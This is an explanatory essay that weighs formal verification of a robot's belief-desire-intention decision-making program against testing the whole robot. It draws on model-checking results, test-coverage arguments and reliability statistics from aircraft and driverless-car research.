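# Does proving a robot's decision-making correct give more certainty than testing the whole robot?

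## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous robot makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Engineers want such robots for places where people cannot safely go or cannot react fast enough, such as nuclear waste stores, deep water and orbit. Before one works near people, somebody has to show that it will behave safely, and researchers disagree about how to show this. Some want a mathematical proof about the decision-making software. Others trust only evidence from the complete robot, working in the kind of surroundings where people will use it.

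Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, briefly made the case for proof in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a workshop talk on 28 September 2021 (Fisher, 2021). He considered a robot with a separate decision-making program. Engineers might formally verify the program's decision-making, and then "we can be certain about this". They might simulate, test, verify or monitor the feedback control components. They might also try out the whole system in practice, which "often gives users/regulators more confidence!"

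Fisher claims that the proof gives certainty, which concerns what an engineer can know, and that the practical test gives confidence, which concerns how people feel. He does not say that this confidence is misplaced, or that the test makes anyone more certain. The dispute depends on this difference between certainty and confidence. If testing the whole robot mostly reassures people, a regulator who already has the proof could treat the test as a courtesy to the public. If the test reveals facts about the robot that no proof covers, the confidence is earned, and the regulator would be foolish to skip the test.

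The two claims are also about different things. In Fisher's first statement, "this" refers to the decision-making of one program, whereas users and regulators want confidence in the robot. Someone can be certain about the program and still have good reason to worry about the robot.

Fisher and his colleagues also don't always keep "certainty" and "confidence" apart. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023), a textbook on the method, Dennis and Fisher suggest that the certainty of proofs can ease public fears and give designers more confidence. They present the effect on the public as a hope and report no measurement of it. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), a paper Fisher co-wrote, Webster, Western and colleagues use "confidence" to mean how sure an engineer can be of a result once several independent methods agree on it, which is much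 closer to certainty.

### A robot in layers

Fisher's claim only makes sense for a robot with one identifiable program that makes its important choices. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes such a robot as a stack of layers, and its simplest example is an unmanned aircraft. The bottom layer is the hardware, which is the aircraft itself with its engines, sensors and moving surfaces. The next is the control layer, the software that turns a choice into continuous motion, which in an aircraft is the autopilot. The top layer is the decision-maker, which researchers in this field usually call the agent.

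In an earlier talk, *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) divided the work between the layers by asking what a human pilot does. An autopilot can already hold a path, keep the aircraft steady and plan a route around obstacles. The pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. Without a pilot, the decision-maker has to make those choices. Once the decision-maker has picked a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the decision-maker acts again only when a new destination, a fault or an unexpected situation requires another choice.

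The two layers are designed to exchange little information. The control layer monitors the sensor readings and alerts the decision-maker when one crosses a threshold, so the decision-maker usually receives a yes or no rather than an exact reading. Proof is feasible only because of this simplification. An aircraft's speed, height and angle vary continuously, and their possible combinations may be infinite, but the decision-maker moves among separate, countable states that a computer can work through.

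Fisher and his colleagues favour a kind of decision-making program called a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its programmers write down explicitly what information the program holds about itself and its surroundings (its beliefs, which may be wrong), its long-term goals (its desires), the goals it is currently pursuing (its intentions) and its plans for reaching them. Beliefs, desires and intentions here are names for data that the program stores. The advantage is that an engineer can read off the reason for each choice. A neural network could make the same choices, but the reasons would be much harder to find.

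Dennis and Fisher admit that the boundary between decision-making and feedback control is often difficult to draw. They imagine a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. When it takes shorter steps on the ice, they count this as adaptation, which is a matter for feedback control. If it could turn aside to look at something interesting, that would be a decision. The boundary matters because a proof about the decision-maker covers only the behaviour that the designers chose to put in it.

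Fisher, Dennis and Webster assign each layer its own method:

- For the decision-maker, formal verification of its choices.
- For the control layer, mathematical analysis together with testing in simulated environments.
- For the hardware, testing in real environments.

By 2021 Fisher's version had changed slightly. It added monitoring to the options for the control components, and its practical test was now a test of the whole system. The second change matters because a hardware trial can show whether the sensors and motors work, but a trial of the whole system can also reveal that a decision-maker and an autopilot work badly together even though each works properly alone.

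It is hard to find out how many robots are built this way. In a 2014 interview, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that he had only anecdotal information. Engineers in the aerospace and car industries had given him the impression that separate decision-makers were becoming more common there, often under names such as "executive" or "control module", but he was unsure whether the same was true in robotics. He also said that the decision-maker should be as small as possible, since proving a very large one correct takes too many resources.

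Researchers have continued to design robots this way. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) proposed a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the main decisions, and machine learning is confined to narrower jobs such as classifying images. They aimed to let workers and regulators ask the robot why it had done something and get a usable answer. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot architecture in which a formally verified BDI agent performs a safety function. Both are research designs, so they are poor evidence of what commercial robots use.

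### Proofs, tests and monitors

Every method of checking a robot needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, the rules of British airspace require two aircraft approaching head-on, when there is a danger of collision, to each alter course to the right. Fisher, Dennis and Webster turned this rule into a logical formula about their decision-making program. It requires that whenever the program believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. The formula concerns the program's beliefs, which may not match what is happening in the sky.

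**Formal verification** means proving mathematically, or checking exhaustively, that a program or a model of it satisfies a specification. When the program fails, many of the techniques produce an example run that violates the specification. The most relevant kind here is **model checking**, in which a tool automatically explores every reachable state of the program or model and looks for a violation. Fisher's group applies it to the decision-maker's actual code, so nobody has to trust a hand-made model of the program.

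The certainty in Fisher's claim depends on the word "exhaustive". In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) use it for a method that covers all behaviour over all possible inputs, but add that this refers to the states of the model under examination. Exhaustively checking a complete system of realistic industrial size is currently impossible except in a few special cases. The program also needs something to respond to while the tool explores it, so engineers supply an environment model, a description of the surroundings and inputs that stands in for the world.

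**Simulation-based testing** also replaces the world with a model, usually a more detailed one. Engineers run the robot's software many times in a simulated world and check each run against the specification. They can use the robot's real code and include a good deal of physics, but the runs cover only a sample of what could happen.

**Whole-system testing** means running the complete robot, with its hardware, sensors and software together, in physical conditions. No part of the robot is replaced by a model. Engineers can do only a few runs, because each one takes time and equipment and may put somebody at risk.

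Webster and colleagues describe these three methods as a trade-off between realism and coverage. A model checker can cover every state of a formal model, but that model leaves out most of the physics. A simulator includes more of the physics but covers fewer cases. A physical experiment is the most realistic and covers the fewest cases. Experiments are likely to miss a fault that depends on a rare sequence of events, and model checking is likely to miss one that depends on how a hand grips an object, so I would not read the trade-off as a ranking, and neither do they.

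**Run-time monitoring** checks a stated property while the robot is operating, and raises an alarm or steps in when the property fails. It checks what actually happens, but only in the current run. Fisher and colleagues point out that it is also no use for a property that must never fail, and in the 2021 talk Fisher complained that developers rely on it far too readily.

### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

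Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that the product is what people need. *Product Validation*, part of NASA's guidance on systems engineering, says verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation shows that "the right product was done". Verification in this sense includes ordinary testing as well as proof, and formal verification is one way of doing it.

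A system can pass one and fail the other. NASA warns that this sometimes happens and leads to delay and extensive rework. The head-on rule shows how it could happen with a proof. The formula requires a course to the right but does not specify how sharply the aircraft should turn. A decision-maker could satisfy it in every reachable state while ordering turns too gentle to avoid a collision. The mistake would be in the specification, not the proof, and somebody would have to find it another way, perhaps by flying the aircraft or just by showing the formula to a pilot.

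So Fisher's "certain" has to mean certain relative to a specification that people wrote. A trial of the whole robot has the same limit when the testers only check written requirements. But a trial can also show the robot to its future users in the place where they will use it, and they may notice a need nobody wrote down.

The regulators in Fisher's third statement decide whether to certify a system. **Certification** is an independent body's determination that a system complies with the applicable regulations, and Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe it as a negotiation in which the applicant has to convince an authority that the relevant safety requirements have received proper attention. The applicant often presents the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for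 a stated use. The regulator's confidence matters however good the proof is, because an unmanned aircraft that needs approval will not fly without it.

### Prove, test or combine

People who want to prove the decision-making program correct point out that a proof covers every choice the program could make, which no number of trial runs can do. People who want to judge the whole robot reply that a robot injures someone by moving, and that its movements depend on sensors, motors and control software that the proof leaves out. Others think engineers should use both kinds of evidence and pay attention to how they fit together.

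Fisher holds the third view. The 2021 talk recommends a mixture of methods and repeats this in its closing remarks. Webster and colleagues wrote that no single technique is adequate to cover the whole system in practice. Fisher and colleagues reviewed five methods, from model checking to software testing, and concluded that none was a "golden bullet". So the leading advocates of proof do not claim that it is enough. The remaining dispute is over how much a proof about one program adds to the case for the whole robot, and whether it can replace any of the testing.

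Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to combine methods in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop in which Fisher and Dennis took part. Engineers can use the method that best suits each part of the robot, as in the layered scheme of 2013, or apply several methods to the same part. **Corroborative verification** is a version of the second approach in which engineers check one requirement by several methods and investigate every disagreement between them. Webster and colleagues did this for a robot that hands a table leg to a person. A disagreement may come from an error in a model or in the written requirement rather than a fault in the robot.

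Nobody has yet worked out how to combine the results of different techniques for checking a robot. Farrell and colleagues list as open questions whether the techniques give different levels of confidence and whether the combined confidence can be quantified. They are also not sure that two techniques applied to the same robot always check the same property.

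## The case for proving the decision-maker correct

Engineers can keep improving a model of a robot's surroundings, but it will always leave something out. Fisher, Dennis and Webster base their argument on this limitation. No proof can establish for certain what will happen when a robot acts, because the proof would only be about the model.

They conclude that engineers should instead prove the decision-maker correct. It picks from a limited set of options using mostly yes-or-no information, so a computer can check every choice the decision-maker could make, whatever information arrives. The proof can't cover the results of those choices.

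Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, prefer to prove something narrower and state each assumption openly, rather than put a detailed but inexact model of the world into the proof. With such a model, they argue, the guarantee would depend on assumptions buried in it, where users and even the modellers might not notice them. For example, a customer told that a robot will never hit anyone can't easily find out that the proof assumed a dry floor.

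Dennis and colleagues also have a practical reason for checking the decision-making separately from the physics. The usual mathematical tool for treating software and physics together is the hybrid automaton, a set of states, each with its own equations of motion. Programs that check hybrid automata work poorly on complicated decision-making, and they check a model of the robot's software, whereas Dennis and colleagues want to check the software itself.

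### From what happens to what the program believes

A conventional safety property is □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not", and "bad" stands for whatever the engineers want to avoid, such as a collision. Dennis and colleagues replace this with □B¬bad, where B means "the program believes". They likewise change the success property from ◊good (something good eventually happens) to ◊B good (the program eventually believes that it has happened).

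□¬bad is about the world, so a crate falling off a shelf could make it false however good the software is, but □B¬bad concerns only the data stored in the program. The world can affect that data only through the program's inputs, and the checker can try all of them.

The formula □B¬bad, which Dennis and colleagues translate as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", requires the program to always believe that nothing bad is happening. The translation only requires that the program never believe something bad is happening. Their property language allows B only in front of a simple statement, so an engineer who uses it has to check the weaker version, ¬B bad. A program that has received no information about a hazard passes that check.

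Fisher, Dennis and Webster add a rule about intentions:

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here φ is something the program might try to achieve, and I means "the program intends". If the program believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ. For example, a robot must not intend to cross a room if its stored beliefs imply that crossing it will end in a collision.

The rule doesn't account for degrees of risk. Almost any movement near people carries a small chance of harm, and sometimes every available option is bad. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recognise this, and would like to prove that the program never picks a course of action that it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options, taking into account how serious each bad outcome would be. Such a proof has to handle probabilities. Fisher told Muehlhauser in 2014 that his group could verify either an agent's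 reasoning or probabilities, but was still working on doing both together. The simple rule suits hazards that a robot can avoid outright, such as moving into a lane that it doesn't believe to be clear.

### Knowing and unknowing danger

A robot might drive into someone because its program had no belief that a person was there, or because it had that belief and chose the route anyway. Fisher, Dennis and Webster think engineers should treat these as different failures. They expect the public to care about the difference too, and they warn that few safeguards can protect people from a robot that is being "vindictive".

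Fisher, Dennis and Webster call a program "innocent" if it caused danger only because its beliefs were inaccurate. The moral vocabulary is a distraction, since a program chooses danger knowingly only in the sense that a particular belief was in its memory when it selected an action. But the distinction is useful because the two kinds of fault need different repairs. If the belief was missing, engineers should look at the sensors and the software that interprets them. If it was present, the fault is in the decision-making, and better sensors won't help. A proof can rule out decision-making faults of this kind before anyone switches the robot on. It doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster leave to a separate analysis.

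They defend this division by comparing the robot with a person. People generally accept that someone has behaved safely if they considered all the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. Nobody demands a guarantee that a driver will never have an accident, so they argue that nobody should demand one from a program.

The case for proof is strongest on the decision-maker's motives. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, people who argue that an aircraft is safe usually assume that the pilot, given the right information and capabilities, will try to keep it safe, and they rarely examine this assumption further. Engineers can inspect a BDI agent's intentions, which nobody can do with a pilot's, so they can replace the assumption with a proof.

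It works less well for competence. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) point out in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* that society trains, examines and certifies pilots and surgeons, but still takes precautions such as adding a co-pilot, because nobody can be sure how they will behave in every situation. Pilots take part of their examination in an aircraft, where the examiner sees their eyesight, judgement and handling together. If robots should meet the same standard as people, a proof about their choices covers only part of it.

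### From program to proof

The method starts with a program in Gwendolen, a language for writing BDI agents. The programmer supplies initial beliefs and goals and a list of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as the arrival of a new goal or belief. The guard is a condition on the program's beliefs and goals that must be true before the program can use the plan. The body is a list of steps, which may include adding or removing beliefs, setting new goals and sending commands to the control layer.

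The program runs in a repeating cycle. It takes in percepts, which are pieces of information from the sensors or the control layer, and updates its beliefs. It then reads any messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step of that plan.

Next, the engineer writes the property to be proved. The property language adds five operators to the usual logic of time:

- **B** (belief): B f is true if f follows from the program's beliefs.
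- **G** (goal): G f is true if f is one of its goals.
- **I** (intention): I f is true if f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for achieving it.
- **A** (action): A f is true if f was the last action by which the program changed its environment.
- **P** (percept): P f is true if f holds in the environment that the engineers have supplied.

Engineers can use G and I to distinguish a goal that is only on the program's list from one the program has started to act on.

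The engineer must then decide what information the program could receive. In the robots that Dennis and colleagues studied, a separate piece of software turns sensor readings into beliefs, so they could go through its code and list every belief it might add or remove. They replaced the world with a small program that supplies random combinations of those beliefs. To simplify, they treated reasoning as instantaneous, so new information can arrive only when the program acts, not while it is deciding.

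The checking tool is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). Gwendolen runs on Java, and AJPF runs the Java code on a modified virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point and try a different continuation. At each random choice, AJPF explores every outcome in turn, whereas an ordinary computer picks one. When percepts are supplied at random, AJPF therefore searches systematically through all the combinations on the engineer's list.

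AJPF checks the property along each run. If a run violates it, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample, and the engineer can trace it to see which beliefs and plans produced the bad choice. If AJPF checks every run and finds no violation, the engineer has proved the property for that program and that list of inputs.

### A worked example

A hospital delivery robot's program might receive three yes-or-no percepts in each cycle: whether a person is near, whether the way is blocked and whether the battery is low. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations per cycle, and 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences over five cycles.

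Between cycles the program remembers two things. One is its current goal, which is either to deliver or to recharge. The other is a count, from 0 to 4, of how many cycles in a row the way has been blocked with nobody near and the battery charged. It updates the count at the end of each cycle, and anything else that happens sets the count back to zero. Once the count has reached four, the robot should back up to clear the jam. The programmer writes this plan, shown here in simplified Gwendolen notation, and puts it at the top of the list, where the program will try it first:

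`+!deliver : { B blocked, B count(4), ~B battery_low } ← reverse;`

The trigger is the goal of delivering, the guard is in the braces, and ~ means "not". The programmer forgot to add `~B person_near`. If the way is blocked for four cycles with nobody nearby, and somebody steps up to the robot in the fifth, the robot reverses even though its program has the belief `person_near`.

Only one of the 32,768 sequences exposes this fault within five cycles. A tester who ran 1,000 sequences at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. A tester who already suspected the fault could run that sequence directly, but finding it would then depend on having suspected it.

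The engineer asks AJPF to check □(A reverse ⇒ ¬B person_near), which means that whenever the robot reverses, its program doesn't believe that a person is near. The checker could find the fault by going through all 32,768 sequences, but it doesn't need to, because many different histories leave the program in the same state. If the robot has just had a clear run with a charged battery and is still delivering, its program has the same goal and the same count whether or not somebody walked past three cycles earlier, so the same things can happen next. The checker records the states it has visited and stops following a run when that run reaches one of them again.

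With two possible goals and five possible counts, the program can be in at most 10 states between cycles. Eight inputs are possible in each state, so the checker has at most 80 steps to examine. Those 80 steps cover runs of any length, even though ten cycles alone allow more than a billion input sequences.

Merging works because the program discards most of its input history. If the count went up to 999, there would be 2,000 states and 16,000 steps, which is still easy to check. If the program kept a complete log of its inputs, no two histories would leave it in the same state, so merging wouldn't help. Engineers who want an exhaustive check therefore have a reason to keep a decision-maker's memory small.

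### A rescue robot and a cruise control

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on several programs. The simplest controlled a robot searching a collapsed building for a survivor. They represented the building as a grid, and the robot could detect a person only in its own square. The robot's goal was to reach a point where it could leave. They proved that it would believe it could leave only if it also believed that it had found the person or that the area was empty. The checker replaced the sensors and tried both possible readings, "person seen" and "no person seen", each time the program needed a sensor reading.

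They also built a cruise control for a car. In 2011, Loos and colleagues had used a method suited to continuous motion to prove that cars would not collide if they obeyed a rule about safe distances. Dennis and colleagues wrote a decision-maker with goals such as driving at the speed limit, and checked that these goals never led it to break the rule. They proved that it accelerated only when it believed the distance was safe. They also proved that a second version, which changed lanes according to the UK Highway Code, did so only when it believed the move was safe.

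| Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot leaves only if it believes the person is found or the area is empty (3 × 3 grid) | 52 | 31 s |
| The same property on a 6 × 6 grid | 187 | 14 min 6 s |
| If it never sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square (3 × 3 grid) | 13 | 14 s |
| Car accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe | 7,127 | 6 min 57 s |
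| Car changes lane only if it believes that is safe | 8,366 | 23 min 19 s |

Each state in the table combines the program's state with the checker's progress through the property. The times come from a dual-core laptop running a 2013 operating system. A modern computer would be faster, but the number of states would be the same.

The small number of states is encouraging. The lane-changing program had seven yes-or-no inputs, or 128 combinations at a time, and the checker still needed only a few thousand states. The checking times are less encouraging, because going from the 3 × 3 grid to the 6 × 6 grid multiplied the states by less than four and the time by about 27. Dennis and colleagues blamed this on how slowly Gwendolen worked through its reasoning rules, which better software could fix. They still called the slowness of the technology their most urgent problem.

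The rescue study also shows how a proof about a robot's beliefs can lead to a conclusion about the world. Dennis and colleagues first proved that the robot would either see the person or believe it had visited every square. They then assumed that the sensors detect the person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always in the square where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. From that result and these assumptions, they proved with an automatic theorem prover that the robot would find the person. Without the assumption that the person stays still, the proof failed, because the robot and a wandering survivor might keep missing each other.

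An engineer can read those assumptions and decide whether to believe them. The assumption about movement needs checking, because the example program recorded that the robot was in the next square before it had moved there. Dennis and colleagues admitted that this would be dangerous in practice, but the proof about the program's choices was still correct.

They used the same approach for two robots, with the searcher messaging a second robot to lift the rubble. They proved separately that the searcher would send the message after finding someone, and that the lifter, on receiving it, would eventually believe the person was free. Together, the two checks took 25 seconds and covered 80 states. Checking both robots at once, on the assumption that messages always arrive, took 78 seconds and covered 254 states. The saving is modest here, but it matters for larger teams because the number of combinations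 multiplies with every robot added.

For the cruise control, the checker tried every combination of inputs, including one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. Trying such combinations makes the search longer and can produce a counterexample that could never happen on a road. Dennis and colleagues were unsure whether to count this as a fault in the method, since a broken sensor might send contradictory signals. A proof that covers every combination still holds for the ones that can occur.

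### How many tests would be enough?

The case for proof is stronger if a decision-maker can't be tested thoroughly. Winikoff and Cranefield investigated whether BDI programs can be, by counting the paths that a run could take through a program. They considered a set of tests adequate only if it covered every path. They use "whole system" to mean the complete program, not a physical robot.

Most of the paths arise because a BDI program responds to a failed plan by trying another plan for the same goal. A goal with two plans, each consisting of a single action, gives six paths. The program succeeds in four of them, since either plan can work at the first attempt or after the other has failed. In the remaining two, both plans fail, in one order or the other.

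Now give a new goal two plans, each made up of an action, a sub-goal like the one just described, and another action. One of these plans can succeed in four ways, because the sub-goal can. It can fail in seven ways:

- The opening action fails (1 way).
- The sub-goal fails (2 ways).
- The sub-goal succeeds and the closing action fails (4 ways).

The new goal can succeed in 2 × 4 = 8 ways at the first attempt and in 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 ways after one failed plan, or 64 in total. It can fail in 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 ways, so adding one layer increases the number of paths from 6 to 162.

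Winikoff and Cranefield extended this to a program with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Adding failure handling raised the number of successful paths from 128 to about 6.33 × 10¹², and the number of unsuccessful ones from 614 to about 1.82 × 10¹³. Testing them all at one test a second would take more than 750,000 years. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

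The unsuccessful paths are also hard to reach. In another of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, each action had a 5 per cent chance of failing. The program's main goal failed 72 per cent of the time without failure handling and 0.81 per cent of the time with it. Failure handling makes the robot much more reliable for its users, but it also means that testers will rarely see the main goal fail. Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing a complete BDI program is not a feasible way to assure that it is correct.

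In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) later considered a less demanding standard, under which tests must take every branch in the program at least once but need not try every combination of branches. The same program of 62 actions would need 141 tests, which any competent team could run. An ordinary program of the same size would need at most 62, or 122 with a realistic amount of error handling, so the BDI program is harder to test by this measure, but not dramatically so.

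Winikoff describes branch coverage of a BDI program (141 tests) as a minimum, and thinks there are good arguments for counting paths (24 trillion) when a program's behaviour depends on its history. Branch coverage wouldn't be enough for the hospital robot, because a single test in which it reverses with nobody near would cover the branch containing the faulty plan without revealing the fault. But counting every path overstates the tests needed, since it treats two histories as different even when they leave the program in the same state. The path count proves that testers can't try everything, but not that they will miss the faults that matter.

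Practice provides better evidence for that, though not much. In a satellite study that Dennis and colleagues report in the same paper, model checking found errors that simulation and physical testing had missed.

Fisher and his colleagues favour BDI agents partly because engineers can read and verify them. But the backup plans in these agents create so many possible paths that testing is hard. Removing the backup plans would leave fewer paths to test, but the robot would then recover from fewer failures. A designer who keeps the backup plans therefore has a good reason to want an exhaustive check as well.

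### Keeping the program small enough

The size of a program determines whether it can be checked exhaustively. Winikoff and Cranefield thought model checking promising because it can cover a huge number of cases without checking each one individually. But in 2014 they judged that it could still handle only quite small agent systems, and that formal methods were not yet ready for agent systems of industrial size. None of the programs that Dennis and colleagues checked is large, so they don't contradict this.

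The method was still in use in 2025, when Safe-ROS used a verified BDI agent to perform a safety function. That job is narrower than making all of a robot's important choices, and it suits a method that works best on small programs.

Fisher wants the decision-maker kept small. He told Muehlhauser that people can still read an agent's rules when there are many of them, but that proof methods don't scale as well. He hoped that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, could replace a probabilistic network with 100,000 nodes. He also kept planning out of the agent. Separate software in the lower layers works out possible plans, and the agent chooses among them.

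This makes the proof manageable but narrows its scope. Engineers can show that the agent never picks a plan it believes is dangerous. The agent can satisfy that property and still choose a bad plan if the planning software offers only poor plans or labels a dangerous one as safe.

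## The case for testing the whole robot

A robot's decision-making can injure someone only through something with weight or energy, such as a wheel, an arm or a battery. Engineers who want to test the whole robot therefore look for evidence about the complete machine in its surroundings.

### Accidents with nothing broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that safety is a property of whole systems. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its requirements under the conditions its designers assumed, while a system is safe if it causes no accidents. Leveson thinks a system built from reliable parts is not necessarily safe, though many engineers expect it to be.

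One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for that equipment. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so their program caused the crash by shutting down the descent engines too early. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers of the overall system had overlooked how the two would interact.

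A proof about the software's choices would not have prevented this. An engineer might have checked □(A shut_down ⇒ B landed), in the notation of Dennis and colleagues, which means that the program shuts down the engines only when it believes it has landed. The program satisfied that condition during the crash. A test in which the real legs unfolded while the real software read their signals could have exposed the mistake, even if no tester had suspected it.

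A system can also be safe despite a faulty part, because designers can make it fail into a safe state. A delivery robot whose program sometimes picks a bad route may never hit anyone if a separate scanner stops the wheels whenever something comes close. Testing the whole robot includes the scanner's effect, but checking the program alone would reveal only the bad routes.

In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a review of 247 papers on testing robots, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) write that failures often emerge from interactions among software components, as well as from faults in single components and from unpredictable surroundings. Their running example is a robot waiter. One program estimates the robot's position from laser scans and wheel movements, and other programs use the estimate to plan motion and avoid obstacles. The programs all run at once and update at different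 rates. A planner could therefore work exactly as specified and still steer the robot into a table, because the robot has moved since its position was correctly estimated. Engineers who check each program separately have little chance of noticing this problem. Chur and colleagues found that only seven of the papers dealt mainly with integration tests, which check components together, and only four with end-to-end tests.

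Physical tests also check assumptions that nobody wrote down. An environment model contains only what somebody thought to include, but a real hospital corridor may have a glass door that the robot's laser passes through, or a child who deliberately blocks its way. Testers can discover such problems without anticipating them if they run the robot in enough corridors.

Leveson accepts the premise of this argument but not its conclusion. She writes that thorough testing could once remove design errors before use, but that modern systems are too complex for that. She wants engineers to look for dangerous interactions in the whole system's design and remove them there.

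Developers of driverless cars put much more weight on trials. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet hard situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car. If the cars couldn't handle many of these, Waymo argues, their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers. This is the most persuasive form of the argument for whole-system testing because it requires no theory of what might go wrong, though it does require a great many miles of driving.

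### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same chance p of failing. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. When pn equals 3, this is about 0.05. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, the robot would complete all n trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. If a robot makes 300 deliveries without hitting anyone, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it hits someone on fewer than one delivery in 100.

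Software can have a failure rate even though a program in the same state with the same input normally does the same thing. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but its inputs from the world arrive more or less at random, so an incorrect program produces its errors at random times.

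The 3/n rule applies to any robot, whatever software it runs, and the testers don't have to understand how the robot makes its choices. However, they do have to run many trials.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US road death rate had recently been 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles driven without a failure, C is the confidence required and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. With C at 0.95, the numerator is about −3, which gives the 3 in the 3/n rule. The denominator is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. By 2024 the US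 death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would reduce the distance to about 250 million miles.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no one dies during the test. If one person dies, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Matching human drivers is a modest aim, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a car's failure rate accurately, or to show that it is 20 per cent lower than the human rate.

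| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it is about this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than this (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

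Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. They called road testing essential because conditions on public roads are so varied, but they objected to relying on it alone. The table also shows why people who disagree about a fleet's driving record can be addressing different questions. The same record can provide ample evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths.

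Aircraft need much more testing. A common target for the most critical equipment is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli got a larger figure because they used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met that target would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

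*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why a target as strict as one failure per billion hours can make sense. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate still gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. An aircraft carries many critical systems, so a passenger would want each to be at least this good.

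Littlewood and Strigini also treated the problem as one of belief. They imagined an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing should be

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. An observer must watch a billion hours without failure to be even 50 per cent sure of another billion. Someone who starts with good grounds for confidence, which might include a proof, can be more confident after the same test. But Littlewood and Strigini found that a short test adds little to those grounds. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in that figure almost from the start.

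The discussion so far assumes that the software stays the same throughout the test. In practice, engineers fix each fault they find, and at first this helps a great deal. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system through 130 failures. After the 40th, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the testers could then expect between failures, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

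### 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project has since become Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles on city streets without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo has now covered the distances that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical for measuring injury rates, but it did so by running a taxi service rather than by testing cars before release, so the people in and around the cars were part of the trial.

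According to Waymo, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 per cent fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where average human drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent lower, with about 3 instead of 58. Waymo counts every crash that meets its criteria, regardless of who was at fault.

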